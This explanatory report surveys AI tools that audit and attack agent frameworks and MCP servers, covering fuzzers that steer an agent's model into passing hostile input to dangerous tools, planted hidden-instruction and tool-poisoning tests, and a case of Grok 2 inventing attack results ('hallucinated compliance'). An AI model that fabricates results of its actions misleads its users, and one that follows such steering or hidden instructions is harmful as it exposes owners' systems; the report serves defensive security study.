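The study compared three sets of instructions. The minimal prompt asked for security flaws. The detailed prompt added about 27 categories of flaw, advice on recognizing false alarms and a catalogue of ways around login checks. A third version added a call graph, which maps which functions call which, and hints about sources and sinks. The table shows the average number of confirmed flaws over two runs. The percentage in brackets is the share of findings that reviewers rejected or could not resolve after the model's own recheck.

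| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 (10.0%) | 86.5 (6.5%) | 80.0 (5.3%) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 (18.4%) | 91.5 (11.2%) | 87.0 (18.3%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 (13.3%) | 71.5 (28.4%) | 42.0 (29.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 (32.3%) | 21.0 (20.8%) | 25.5 (32.9%) |

Galea Curmi and Wilde mainly compare the first and last columns, which show large gains for the three weaker models and none for GPT-5.5. The middle column, however, shows that the detailed prompt helped every model, while adding the call graph to it helped only Gemma, the smallest, and reduced the yield of the other three. These results indirectly support AI-Infra-Guard's plain-language criteria, which resemble the detailed prompt. But GLM-5.1's rate of false reports more than doubled with that prompt, so careful instructions about what not to report don't always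 reduce false reports.

The numbers are rough, since GLM-5.1 with the call graph found 29 flaws in one run and 55 in the other. GPT-5.5 did best, with 91 flaws, when a different program built the call graph, and the facts from the two programs overlapped by only 28%. Another version made querying the graph optional, and Gemma queried it in only 3 of 32 batches of files in each run.

Context had a clearer benefit in *Antaeus* (2026), which tested a tool for finding logic flaws that depend on how a whole repository uses a function. With GPT-5.4, the tool detected 14 known flaws. It detected 9 without extra information about the function itself and 8 without information about the wider repository. The two results may be compatible, because DeepSec's agents could open other files themselves, so a prepared map may have repeated what a strong model would have found anyway.

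*Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) tested a group of agents on 100 vulnerable Python samples and 102 fixed ones, with and without showing them examples of similar code. Without examples, the agents flagged 92.0% of the vulnerable samples and 94.1% of the fixed ones. With examples, they flagged 82.7% and 85.0%. The examples made the agents flag fewer samples, but didn't help them tell vulnerable code from fixed code.

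That test also shows why recall can mislead when a tool combines several agents. An agent that checked only for security problems flagged 65.7% of the vulnerable samples. The full group, which flagged a sample if any agent did, flagged 82.7% of them, but it flagged the fixed samples slightly more often than the vulnerable ones.

The choice of model affects the results. Yang and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard's skill scanner with nine models and identical audit instructions. Recall varied little, from 94.9% to 99.7%, but the share of harmless skills wrongly flagged ranged from 1.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.7% with GPT 5.5. The test concerned malicious packages, so these rates may not apply to coding mistakes in MCP servers.

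Galea Curmi and Wilde tried 24 combinations of model and agent program with the detailed prompt. Together, the combinations found 265 security flaws. The best one found 160 of these over two runs. Thirty-eight were found by only one model. A team running a second audit may therefore gain more from switching models than from adjusting the context further.

### Reviewing the findings

A review stage meant to remove false alarms can also remove real flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde checked 1,232 reports that 12 models had rejected when reviewing their own work, and 680 proved correct. Many of these duplicated findings the same model had kept. Excluding duplicates, the models had rejected about 10% of the real defects they had found, including both security flaws and ordinary bugs.

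Models with similar false-report rates lost very different shares of the real defects they had found. GPT-5.6 Sol had a false-report rate of 5.9% for security findings and kept 98.2% of its real defects. One version of DeepSeek V4 Pro had a rate of 5.5% but kept only 77.4%. The two would have seemed about equal if compared only by the quality of their final reports.

*Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found the same trade-off in a tool that, like Praetorian's, examines code changes. The tool's last stage rechecks suspicious fragments before reporting them. Removing that stage raised recall and the combined score for precision and recall, but caused more false alarms. Whether to keep the stage depends on whether a missed flaw would harm the user more than an hour spent on a false alarm.

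Some filters seem to lose fewer true detections. *Antaeus* discards spurious conditions by comparing numerical representations of the code, without querying a model again. This removed about a quarter of the false alarms and no true detections. Even so, 1,732 false alarms remained with Opus 4.7 and 3,606 with GPT-5.4, far too many for most projects to check by hand.

*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) reports a pre-registered experiment that removed the verifier from an agent that attacks deliberately vulnerable lab systems. The median precision of the agent's reports fell from 47.1% to 35.3%, while recall did not change significantly. A further experiment separated the model that judged the findings from the fixed rules for accepting them. The improvement came from the model, and the fixed rules alone removed no false alarms. The full design kept 93.8% of the true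 candidates, but this estimate was too uncertain to meet the target set in advance. The agent attacked running systems, so its rates may differ from those of a code auditor.

Adding a review by a different model can catch more errors than having the original model review its work twice. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 64 errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from using a stronger reviewer than from using a different one. A lightweight model from another company was no better than the original.

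Song's results are weak evidence about security audits. Most of the planted errors were not security flaws. Song used an automatic matcher to identify which errors each review had found, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Song also excluded one run because its origin was uncertain. Finally, the experiment measured how many errors the reviewers found themselves, not how well they judged another auditor's findings.

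Adding more reviewers doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some whose job was to argue against the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

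## How does an AI tool attack a running framework?

Reading code often doesn't show whether an attacker can reach a flaw on an installed copy with the settings people use. A tool can test this by attacking the copy, but then it gets only the system's responses. If the target is an agent, a language model also interprets the tool's input and may change it before it reaches the code.

### The attack loop

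Most of these tools repeat the same few steps. Take OpenClaw's browser-control server, which once started without requiring a login. To find this flaw, a tool would first map the interface by finding which ports respond and what kinds of request they accept. It would then form a hypothesis, such as that the browser port doesn't check the caller's access token, and send a request without one. An error about a missing token would count against the hypothesis. An error about a missing field would suggest that the request had passed the login check, so the tool would add the field and try again. To confirm the flaw, it could tell the browser to open a page on the tool's own machine and check that the visit arrives.

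*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes an open-source tool called MAPTA that divides this loop among agents with three roles. A coordinator lists likely weak points, ranks the probes, and runs each probe itself or delegates it. Sandbox agents do the delegated work with a shell and Python. Once the coordinator has what an attack needs, such as a valid login, it writes a short demonstration of the attack and states the expected effect. A validation agent then runs the demonstration and returns a pass or fail with evidence. MAPTA stops when it has a validated attack or reaches a limit on time, cost or tool calls.

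Each sandbox agent has its own conversation with the model, so its trial and error doesn't fill the coordinator's context. But all the agents on a job share one container, so a login cookie or file that one obtains is available to the others.

PentAGI, an open-source system from VXControl, instead uses an orchestrator to direct three specialist agents, according to Help Net Security's *PentAGI*. A researcher gathers information and looks up known flaws, a developer plans the attack, and an executor runs commands in containers that come with more than 20 standard security tools. The project recommends keeping these containers on a separate server because they may run untrusted code. The article gives no test results and mentions no agent dedicated to checking findings.

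It is hard to tell whether dividing the work among several agents helps. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) points out that the published systems also differ in their models and tools, so nobody can credit a result to the architecture without testing a plain agent on the same model. MAPTA's benchmark result doesn't show whether the division helps, because the coordinator worked alone in that test. David and Gervais used the full team only on open-source repositories, and they report no single-agent run on those.

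### MAPTA's results and costs

The benchmark, from the security company XBOW, consists of 104 small web applications, each with a planted flaw and a hidden string called a flag. MAPTA ran on GPT-5 and received each application's address and a short description, but no source code. It had to produce the flag to solve a challenge, and it did so in 80 of the 104.

| Class of flaw | Solved |
|---|---|
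| Broken authorization | 24 of 29 |
| Cross-site scripting | 13 of 23 |
| Template injection (input runs as part of a page template) | 11 of 13 |
| Command injection | 6 of 8 |
| SQL injection | 5 of 6 |
| SSRF | 3 of 3 |
| Misconfiguration | 3 of 3 |
| Exposed sensitive data | 2 of 2 |
| Weak cryptography | 1 of 1 |
| Broken authentication | 1 of 3 |
| Blind SQL injection | 0 of 3 |

These counts leave 10 challenges but 11 successes for the two remaining classes, so one of the counts is probably slightly wrong. Many classes have too few challenges for a reliable success rate.

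In blind SQL injection, the database's answer never appears in the page, so the tester has to infer it from signs such as the server's response time. MAPTA's failures there suggest that the loop works best when a response clearly shows whether the last attempt got closer. Its good results on authorization are more encouraging for agent frameworks, since many of OpenClaw's gateway flaws are authorization flaws. But OpenClaw is far larger than these applications, and a real target doesn't come with a description that may hint at the flaw.

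The whole run cost $21.38 in model fees. Successful attempts had a median cost of 7 cents and a median time of 96 seconds, compared with 36 cents and 509 seconds for failures. David and Gervais therefore suggest giving up after about 40 tool calls, 30 cents or 300 seconds. The 40-call limit alone would have lost about 5% of the successes. They also warn that the difficulty of the challenges probably explains both the long runs and the failures. An attack on a large framework may need many more steps, so these limits could end it too early.

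A more specialized tester can be cheaper but find fewer flaws. *AWE* (2026) describes a system with a separate procedure for each class of web flaw. The system solved 54 of the same challenges for $7.73, or about 14 cents per solved challenge, compared with 27 cents for MAPTA. AWE ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a different model from MAPTA's, which may explain some of the difference in both cost and results.

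For the repository tests, David and Gervais gave MAPTA's full team the source code of ten popular open-source applications, each with 51,000 to 1.3 million lines. MAPTA installed each application in isolation and attacked it. It reported 19 flaws in six of them, 14 of which David and Gervais rated High or Critical. The average assessment cost $3.67 and took 51 minutes. One application had a command injection flaw in a database export function. Another sent its model provider's secret key to every visitor's browser, and a third let remote clients switch on a tool that could write files. Ten findings were under review for CVE numbers when the paper appeared.

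MAPTA found no flaws in Appsmith, Directus, Gitea or Grafana. Those four assessments cost between $1.73 and $2.11 each, while four of the six that found flaws cost between $4.85 and $8.02. MAPTA may have done more work where it found promising leads, or it may have stopped early on the four applications where it found no flaws. Either way, finding no flaws after $2 of testing is weak evidence that an application is secure.

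### Identifying deployed software

A tester with many servers to assess needs to know what each one runs before attacking. AI-Infra-Guard identifies the software with 107 fixed rules, called fingerprints, and no language model. The rules match distinctive text in a page, a response header, the site's icon or a digest of the response. For example, the rule for Dify, a platform for building agents, matches either a certain page title or a known icon.

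If a fingerprint matches, the scanner sends another request to find the product's version, then checks that version against its list of known flaws. For some products, finding the version takes several steps. With MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, the scanner has to fetch the landing page, find the address of a script in it, download the script and search it for the version number. Yang and colleagues wrote a small program to do this because their rule format couldn't express these steps.

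Irregular version names are a wider problem. If a rule covers everything before 0.8.0 and the installed copy is called "b7824" or "latest", an ordinary scanner may stop with an error or silently give the wrong answer. AI-Infra-Guard therefore converts such names into numbers first. This makes the comparison possible, but the conversion can cause errors of its own:

| Reported version | Converted to | Possible error |
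|---|---|---|
| b7824 | 7824 | None, if the rule also uses build numbers |
| 2.3.dev | 2.3.0 | An early development copy looks as new as the finished release |
| 1.0.0rc1 | 1.0.0 | The scanner misses a flaw that the developers fixed just before the final release |
| latest | A maximum value | The scanner misses every flaw with a known fixed version, even on a year-old copy |
| No version | 0 | The scanner reports flaws that the copy may not have |

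When the scanner can't extract a version, it reports every known flaw for the product. In addition, 87 of its 1,443 flaw rules never check the version. The scanner labels findings by confidence so that users can give less weight to matches made without checking the version.

AI-Infra-Guard can test running MCP servers by connecting as a client. It lists the server's tools with their descriptions and input formats, and has a model write test inputs for the dangerous tools. It then calls those tools and judges only their responses, because it wrote any injection attempts in the requests itself. A response containing the database's contents, for example, is evidence of a flaw.

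These calls go straight to the tool's code, so they can show that a tool is unsafe, but not that an agent's model would ever pass it such an input.

### Getting an attack through the model

A fuzzer is a program that sends many varied inputs to another program and checks for signs of a fault. Conventional fuzzers vary their inputs by changing individual bits or characters. This rarely works on an agent, because the model selects a particular tool only when the request is intelligible. Three research tools solve this by combining source code analysis with requests in ordinary language.

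| Tool | Targets | Confirmed flaws | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | 20 agent applications | 34, in 14 applications | LLMSmith |
| ChainFuzzer | 20 agent applications with 998 tools | 365, in 19 applications | Versions of itself with parts removed |
| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 MCP server repositories | 106 | MCPSafetyScanner and Cisco's MCP Scanner |

#### AgentFuzz

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a popular agent, in which one of the document-search tools ran part of its input as code if the input contained a certain phrase. To exploit this, an attacker had to make the model choose that tool over two others and pass it the phrase unchanged.

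AgentFuzz first searches the source code for chains of function calls that end in a dangerous operation. Developers usually name tools after what they do, so a language model can use the names in a chain to write a request that should trigger that chain. AgentFuzz sends the request and records which functions run. It then scores the request by how well its meaning fits the target tool and how close the program came to the dangerous operation.

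AgentFuzz then revises the most promising requests in one of two ways. It can change the task so that the agent chooses a different tool. If the right tool ran but a condition in the code blocked the attack, it compares the tool's input with the original request to find which words to change. AgentFuzz uses predefined checks to detect whether a request has triggered the flaw.

AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 20 applications that offered web services. Existing tools had missed 24 of these flaws, and the 34 led to 23 CVE numbers. Liu and colleagues confirmed that an attacker could exploit all 34. They report a precision of 100%, 33 times that of LLMSmith, which implies about 3% for LLMSmith. LLMSmith reports any chain of calls from a user-facing function to a dangerous operation without testing it. Much of AgentFuzz's advantage in precision therefore probably comes from running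 the attacks, and any tool that did so would share it.

Directed fuzzing can also find flaws that let an attacker exhaust an agent's resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* presents AgentDoS, which searches for requests that make an agent use excessive resources. It found 36 such flaws in 16 of the 20 open-source agents tested.

#### ChainFuzzer

Some flaws appear only when an agent uses several tools in turn. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking an agent to find a software patch. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's code run on the machine.

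ChainFuzzer starts with tools that contain a dangerous operation and works backwards. It links two tools if one returns something the other accepts, or if one saves a file or database record that the other can read. A language model then discards sequences that no realistic task would need. In a manual check of 200 of the remaining sequences, 183 were correct at every link.

To make the agent follow a sequence of tool calls reliably, ChainFuzzer writes a request, runs the agent and compares the tools it called with the intended ones. It revises the request until the agent follows the sequence five times in a row. In the sample, these revisions raised the share of runs that completed the sequence from 27% to 95%. ChainFuzzer then adds a hostile input, either in the user's request or in outside content such as a web page, and tries other versions if the model blocks the first.

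The 20 target applications included OpenClaw, AutoGPT and Langflow. Of the 365 flaws, 302 needed more than one tool. The run used 120.8 million tokens and took 68 hours, or about 3.4 hours per application. Wu and colleagues didn't compare ChainFuzzer with any other tool, but they measured what each part contributed. ChainFuzzer found 63 flaws without searching for sequences, 96 without repairing requests and 132 without varying hostile inputs.

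The 365 flaws aren't comparable with a count of advisories. ChainFuzzer identified only 199 tools with a dangerous operation, so some tools must have more than one flaw, and a single repair might remove all the flaws in a tool. Some flaws may also be intended behaviour, because ChainFuzzer counts a command-execution flaw as soon as hostile input reaches the operation, which could happen by design in an agent with a general-purpose shell. In 225 cases the hostile input came from the user. On OpenClaw, anyone permitted to message the agent already shares its authority, so the maintainers might reject many reports of attacks that start with user input. Wu and colleagues don't say how many findings any project's maintainers accepted.

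#### VIPER-MCP

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests MCP servers through an agent instead of calling their tools directly. It excludes tools meant to run arbitrary commands, which avoids one source of doubt about ChainFuzzer's count. The system first uses CodeQL, which traces data through source code, to find routes from a tool's input to a command, a web request or a file operation. A second pass identifies the tool each route belongs to, because an alert that names only a file doesn't show which tool the agent should call.

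VIPER-MCP then writes four differently worded requests for each route and gives them to an agent connected to the server. Monitoring code inside the server records whether the hostile value reaches the dangerous operation. A language model gives each attempt two scores out of ten, one for choosing the right tool and one for how far the value got. VIPER-MCP rewrites the request if the agent chose the wrong tool, and changes only the value if the agent chose the right tool but the value didn't reach the operation.

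The two kinds of revision are separate because models often alter what they pass on. One server used a project number from a web address to build a file path without checking that it was a number. The agent's model kept replacing the test value with an ordinary number, and VIPER-MCP needed five rounds to produce a visible effect. A tester that tried only once would have missed the flaw. The model's corrections give some accidental protection, but an attacker can also keep trying.

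The scan of 39,884 repositories found 106 confirmed flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers when the paper appeared. In a sample of 500 servers, scanning took an average of about 15 minutes per server. At that rate, a single machine would need more than a year to scan the whole collection.

Sun and colleagues also compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws:

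| Tool | Vulnerable servers detected | Safe servers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 | 56 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 35 | 32 |

The test favours VIPER-MCP, which had itself discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it detected all 67 again, it found 53 of the other 63, or 84%, which is still far better than either rival's overall result. The other scanners also had a broader job. Cisco's, for instance, assesses tools by their descriptions and checks them against security policies, so a warning about a powerful tool counted as a false alarm here even if the tool's operator might have wanted it. All ten of VIPER-MCP's misses involved types of flaw it doesn't yet cover, such as SQL injection.

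### Testing by conversation alone

A tester often has no access to the source code of a deployed agent and can only talk to it, as its users do. AI-Infra-Guard has a module for such cases, which starts by sending the agent questions about its abilities. The module then runs four workers in parallel to check for leaked data, misuse of tools, following instructions hidden in content, and unauthorized access to other people's data or to functions. A final stage reviews the results and attaches the relevant exchange to each finding.

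A model can describe an action it never took, so an agent's reply isn't always good evidence. The testers therefore plant marker values. To test whether an agent can be made to fetch a web address, they put a secret string on a page they control and ask the agent for the page in various ways. The worker reports a flaw only if the string appears in a reply. The agent is very unlikely to have guessed the string, so its appearance shows that something fetched the page.

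Whether that is a flaw depends on the agent's purpose. An agent meant to browse the web should be able to fetch a public page, and doing so doesn't show that it can reach private addresses on its operator's network. An agent may also fetch the page without repeating the marker, so a missing marker doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

Markers are weaker evidence in the test for hidden instructions. The worker sends a pretend document containing an instruction to include a marker in the reply. A careful reply that quotes the suspicious instruction without obeying it would also contain the marker. The document is also part of the user's message, whereas a real attack would arrive through a web page, email or file, which the agent might handle differently. The test for unauthorized access is even harder to judge, because the tester may not know whose data the caller is allowed to see.

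Hosted agents usually charge for each exchange and limit how many a user can have, so the module has rules for when to stop. If the agent seems to lack an ability, the worker sends at most one light probe for it. Otherwise, it starts with direct requests and tries more elaborate ones only after a refusal. Once it has confirmed one finding of a given type, it stops looking for that type. The report states how many exchanges the test used.

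These rules save money, but they can leave the report incomplete. An agent with one confirmed leak may have others that the worker never looked for. If an agent wrongly denies having a tool, the worker may skip most of the tests for that tool. Yang and colleagues publish no detection rates for this module.

### Is the weakness in the framework or the model?

A conversational test shows how a framework and a model behave together, so either could cause a failure. Nguyen and Husain (2025) tried to separate the two in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*. They built the same university information system in AutoGen and CrewAI, with seven specialized agents in each, and ran 13 attacks on each framework with each of five models, for a total of 130 tests. All five models have since been superseded, so the measured rates don't describe current installations, but the design is still useful.

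The system resisted 34 of 65 attacks on AutoGen (52.3%) and 20 of 65 on CrewAI (30.8%). The difference looks like a property of the frameworks until the results are split by model:

| Model | Successful attacks on AutoGen (of 13) | Successful attacks on CrewAI (of 13) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Grok 2 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
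| Nova Pro | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 31 | 45 | 14 |

Grok 2 and Nova Pro account for ten of the 14 additional successful attacks on CrewAI. The study would have found a much smaller gap between the frameworks if it had tested only the other three models. Combining each model's results from both frameworks is also misleading, because it makes the five models look almost the same. Each resisted between 10 and 12 of its 26 attacks, but Grok 2 resisted eight on AutoGen and only two on CrewAI.

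All five models did worse on CrewAI, which suggests that the framework has some effect. Nguyen and Husain suggest that the difference comes from how agents pass on work. In AutoGen, an agent must explicitly hand a conversation to another agent, which receives the full history and can also refuse. In CrewAI, a central agent assigns the tasks and may summarize the request, removing signs of an attack. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing how agents pass on work within one framework. They also report only one run of each combination, and a model may respond differently if the same attack is repeated.

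The scoring makes the cause harder to identify. An attack counted as "rejected" if the model refused it or said it lacked the ability, or if the agents passed the task around without progress. The refusal rate therefore combines refusals, which depend mainly on the model, with stalled tasks, which may depend more on how the framework passes work between agents. An attempted attack counted as a success even if an outside safeguard then blocked it. Yet Nguyen and Husain list blocking by the framework among the defences they observed, so it isn't clear how they scored those cases.

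Some of the successes are doubtful too. Grok 2 on CrewAI sometimes invented a result instead of carrying out the attack, which Nguyen and Husain call "hallucinated compliance". It made up a web page for an internal address that didn't exist, and it presented a harmless encoded greeting as a secret from the file system. The results list both attacks as successful. In another test, Grok 2 on CrewAI did run code to contact a cloud provider's internal service, and the attempt failed only because the test machine wasn't in that provider's cloud. A marker value or a log of tool calls would distinguish invented results from real ones. One of the 13 attacks was a request for legitimate student data, which Nguyen and Husain describe as a baseline check. It accounts for two of the successes on AutoGen and three on CrewAI.

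Results also depend on the model that conducts the test. Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on the 130 vulnerable servers with five models as the tester and the same five inside the agent, in all 25 combinations. With GPT-5.4-mini as the tester, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 83 to 88 servers, whichever model the agent used. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the tester, it triggered flaws in at most two, because that model refused to write the tests.

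## What does each kind of finding prove?

A matched release number, an unsafe line of code, a leaked file and an attack success rate can all appear in a security report as "vulnerabilities", although they support different conclusions. Yang and colleagues sort the evidence behind such findings into four classes:

- Signature evidence is a known pattern that a tester can see from outside, such as an affected release number or an exposed settings file.
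- Semantic evidence comes from working out what code or a description means, for instance by tracing an input to a command.
- Behavioural evidence is something a running system does during an interaction, such as revealing a password.
- Statistical evidence is a rate over many attempts, such as the share of hostile prompts that a model obeys.

Yang and colleagues hold that an assessment is valid only if its method can produce the class of evidence that the claim needs. Running the wrong method more often doesn't help. A scanner that matches release numbers, for example, can't show whether an agent would reveal its instructions in conversation. When several methods can produce the right class of evidence, they recommend the one that uses the fewest resources.

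Each layer of the software is assigned one class of evidence: signature evidence for hosting software, semantic evidence for MCP servers and skills, behavioural evidence for deployed agents, and statistical evidence for models. Some flaws don't fit this scheme. GitHub Advisory Database's *Experimental apply_patch may bypass workspace-only checks in opt-in sandbox mounts* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw that no default configuration exposes. According to GitLab, the apply_patch tool did not consistently check paths in folders that some optional sandbox settings make available.

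An auditor can confirm that mistake by reading the code. Whether a particular installation is exposed depends on its owner's settings, which the auditor can't learn from the code or the release number. The flaw still scores 6.8 (Medium) under CVSS version 3 and 7.6 (High) under version 4.

Tool poisoning also needs two classes of evidence. A tester can look for it on a running MCP server without source code, because the server sends its tool descriptions to every client. The tester can find a hostile instruction by reading a description, but must run repeated trials to measure how often a given model follows it.

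A single leaked password proves that a deployed agent can leak a password, but a single refusal doesn't prove that it can't, because the same model may answer differently next time. A claim that an agent resists an attack therefore needs statistical evidence. It works better to match the standard of evidence to each claim than to each layer.

### Verified, version-based and inferred findings

AI-Infra-Guard's scanner for deployed software sorts its findings into three tiers, according to how directly it observed the problem.

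| Tier | What the scanner observed | What a reader may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The server returned sensitive content, such as a file containing a credential | The server exposed that content at the time of the scan | Whether the credential works, and what it unlocks |
| Version-based | The release number falls within an advisory's affected range | The copy probably contains the flawed code | Whether the owner's settings expose the flaw |
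| Inferred | The product matches a rule that has no version condition | Someone has linked the product to this flaw | Whether this copy has the flaw |

The scanner puts a finding in the verified tier only if the response meets strict matching criteria. An exposed agent configuration must be a well-formed settings document, and a file of environment variables must contain a credential that looks random enough to be a real key. A server that answers every request with the same welcome page won't pass these checks, but a decoy set up to attract attackers might.

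Inferred findings vary most in strength. Some rules describe flaws that affect every release, so identifying the product is nearly as good as checking its version. Others cover problems that have no public demonstration, and in one case the flaw was unpublished. Readers have to look at the rule to tell which kind of finding they have. A finding also counts as inferred if the scanner reports it without knowing the version, even if the advisory gives an exact range of affected versions.

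Yang and colleagues similarly grade the findings from their conversational tests by how objective the evidence is. They regard a real secret or a command's output as objective, a planted marker as semi-objective, and evidence of unauthorized access as subjective. When their MCP scanner calls tools on a live server, it doesn't count responses that merely repeat the tester's input, and it gives less weight to leaked test or demonstration data.

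### Five claims about one flaw

When a report calls something a vulnerability, it may combine five separate claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The code is unsafe | A route from an untrusted input to a sensitive operation, without an adequate check |
| An attacker can reach it | The access, permissions and settings that the attack requires |
| An exploit works | A reproducible effect on a running copy |
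| It crosses a boundary in the project's trust model | A comparison between what the attacker was allowed to do and what the exploit achieved |
| It matters in real deployments | The number of installations that meet the conditions, and what an attacker could gain there |

A path traversal flaw in OpenClaw's browser tool shows that different claims can need different evidence. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has a path traversal in browser upload allows local file read* (2026) lists all releases before 2026.2.14 as affected. The tool can attach a file from the gateway's machine to an upload field on a web page. OpenClaw passed the requested file names to Playwright, a browser-control library, without restricting them to a permitted folder. The missing restriction establishes the first claim, that the code is unsafe.

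To reach the flaw, an attacker needs access to the gateway, a valid token or password, and a session in which the owner permits the browser tool. In common default setups, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine and the setup program still creates a token, so a stranger on the internet could not attack the installation directly. The advisory states these conditions, so readers can check them against a particular installation.

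There is good evidence that an exploit works. The advisory credits the reporter with a clear reproduction, and Kennedy lists the flaw among the seven that Endor Labs found and confirmed by developing exploits. Once the browser has attached a file, scripts on the page can read its contents. *Ulysses* (2026) calls proof of exploitability the strongest evidence for a vulnerability, and estimates from a sample that roughly half of advisories lack it. A working exploit is strong evidence for the first three claims in the configuration tested, but it doesn't show whether the last two are true.

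The trust boundary is harder to identify. OpenClaw treats anyone who has authenticated to the gateway as trusted across that gateway, and by default its agent can run host commands without approval. Someone who can already have the agent print any file gains nothing from the upload flaw. The advisory bases its High rating on the impact and doesn't name the boundary. The boundary is most likely the tool policy. An owner might allow the browser in a session but block the shell and file tools, and the flaw would then expose files that the owner had withheld. The developers' fix, which confines uploads to one folder, fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the fourth claim holds only for installations that restrict their tools.

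There is little evidence for the fifth claim. The advisory says the impact is greater if an owner makes the gateway reachable from other machines, but doesn't estimate how many owners do so. Its severity score of 7.1 doesn't depend on that number. An estimate would require counting the gateways that run an affected release, give tokens to less trusted people, and allow the browser while restricting other tools. Yang and colleagues leave large-scale measurement of exposed AI software to future work, and an external scan wouldn't reveal most of these settings anyway.

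### When a working exploit shows no vulnerability

An exploit demonstrates a vulnerability only if it lets the attacker do something that the project meant to prevent. OpenClaw's security policy (2026) excludes reports of attacks that require write access to the agent's settings or memory files, because anyone with that access already controls the agent. The policy also gives an installed plugin the same trust as other code on the machine. By OpenClaw's standard, an installed plugin that reads private files therefore doesn't show a flaw, but a way to load a plugin without authentication would.

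An owner may also have chosen a setting that permits the behaviour. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has a path traversal in apply_patch* (2026) warns that an owner can turn off the workspace limit that fixed this flaw. A tester who turns the limit off on a repaired copy can get the tool to write outside the workspace, as Kennedy did on an older copy. The tester's write follows the owner's choice of setting, whereas Kennedy's broke a limit that the owner could reasonably expect.

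A report can be valid even if the exploit requires a token, because the exploit may achieve more than the token was supposed to allow. In the blog post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's founder lists "if I already have the token I can do bad things" as a typical false report, but the project accepted the browser-upload flaw, which also required a token.

An exploit that needs the owner's privileges can still reveal a flaw if the model is the one using them. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes an owner-only tool that lets the model change OpenClaw's settings. The developers kept a list of settings that the model must not change, but they did not keep it up to date as they added new settings. As a result, the model could alter settings for command execution, network access and credentials.

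The owner was free to change all of these. But OpenClaw trusts the model less than the owner, because hostile text can steer the model. The changes could also survive a restart. The project rated the flaw High. It replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones, so the guard now blocks any setting nobody has considered.

Projects write their own trust models, so judging reports by the trust model lets a project dismiss a risky behaviour as intended. OpenClaw, for example, declares its default of running host commands without approval to be intended. An owner who installs the agent without reading the documentation can still lose files this way, even though the behaviour crosses no official boundary.

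A dispute over the paper *Agents of Chaos* concerns how the tested agents were set up. OpenClaw's founder says that twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks with guardrails disabled, broad shell access and no sandbox. If so, the failures they found are weak evidence about OpenClaw's recommended setup but relevant to anyone who runs it the same way.

Testers can reduce such disputes by turning a project's security requirements into automatic checks before they start. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes 495 of these checks for 13 Android applications. Each one tests a property that the application should preserve, so it can detect a flaw that nobody knew about when the check was written. The best AI agent broke at least one property in 53.8% of the applications when it acted as a malicious app on the same phone, but in only 16.7% when it acted as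 a remote attacker. This gap shows how much a result depends on the access testers give the attacker. The checks make verdicts consistent, but people still have to decide which properties matter.

### When the model chooses the tool call

Kennedy tried ten ways to exploit the `apply_patch` flaw through the model, and nine failed. In five of the failures the model answered without calling the tool, in three it refused, and in one it removed the unsafe part of the path. The remaining approach worked, though not necessarily every time.

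One of the ten approaches Kennedy tried worked, but that doesn't give the attack a 10% success rate, because an attacker who knows which approach works would use that one. To estimate its success rate, a tester would have to repeat it many times under the same conditions, and Kennedy gives no such figure. The advisory's CVSS severity rating lists the attack's complexity as low. CVSS has no separate field for the chance that a model will do what the attacker wants, and this omission is defensible because an attacker can usually try again.

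If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 10% success rate, that chance is 65% after ten attempts and 96% after thirty. Even at a 1% rate, it reaches 95% after 300 attempts. A low success rate offers real protection only if something limits the attacker's attempts, such as a rate limit or an owner who notices the failures.

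An average success rate can hide large differences between attacks. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the US AI Safety Institute found that repeating its attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each try, two tries would have raised the average to 82%. The smaller rise suggests that some attacks nearly always worked and others almost never did, and that repetition mainly helped those in between. A report is therefore more informative if it gives the number of attempts and successes for each attack, along with the model and its settings.

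### The rule of three

Suppose a tester tries an attack 30 times and it never works. If the true success rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, and here n is 30. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate compatible with the result is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect.

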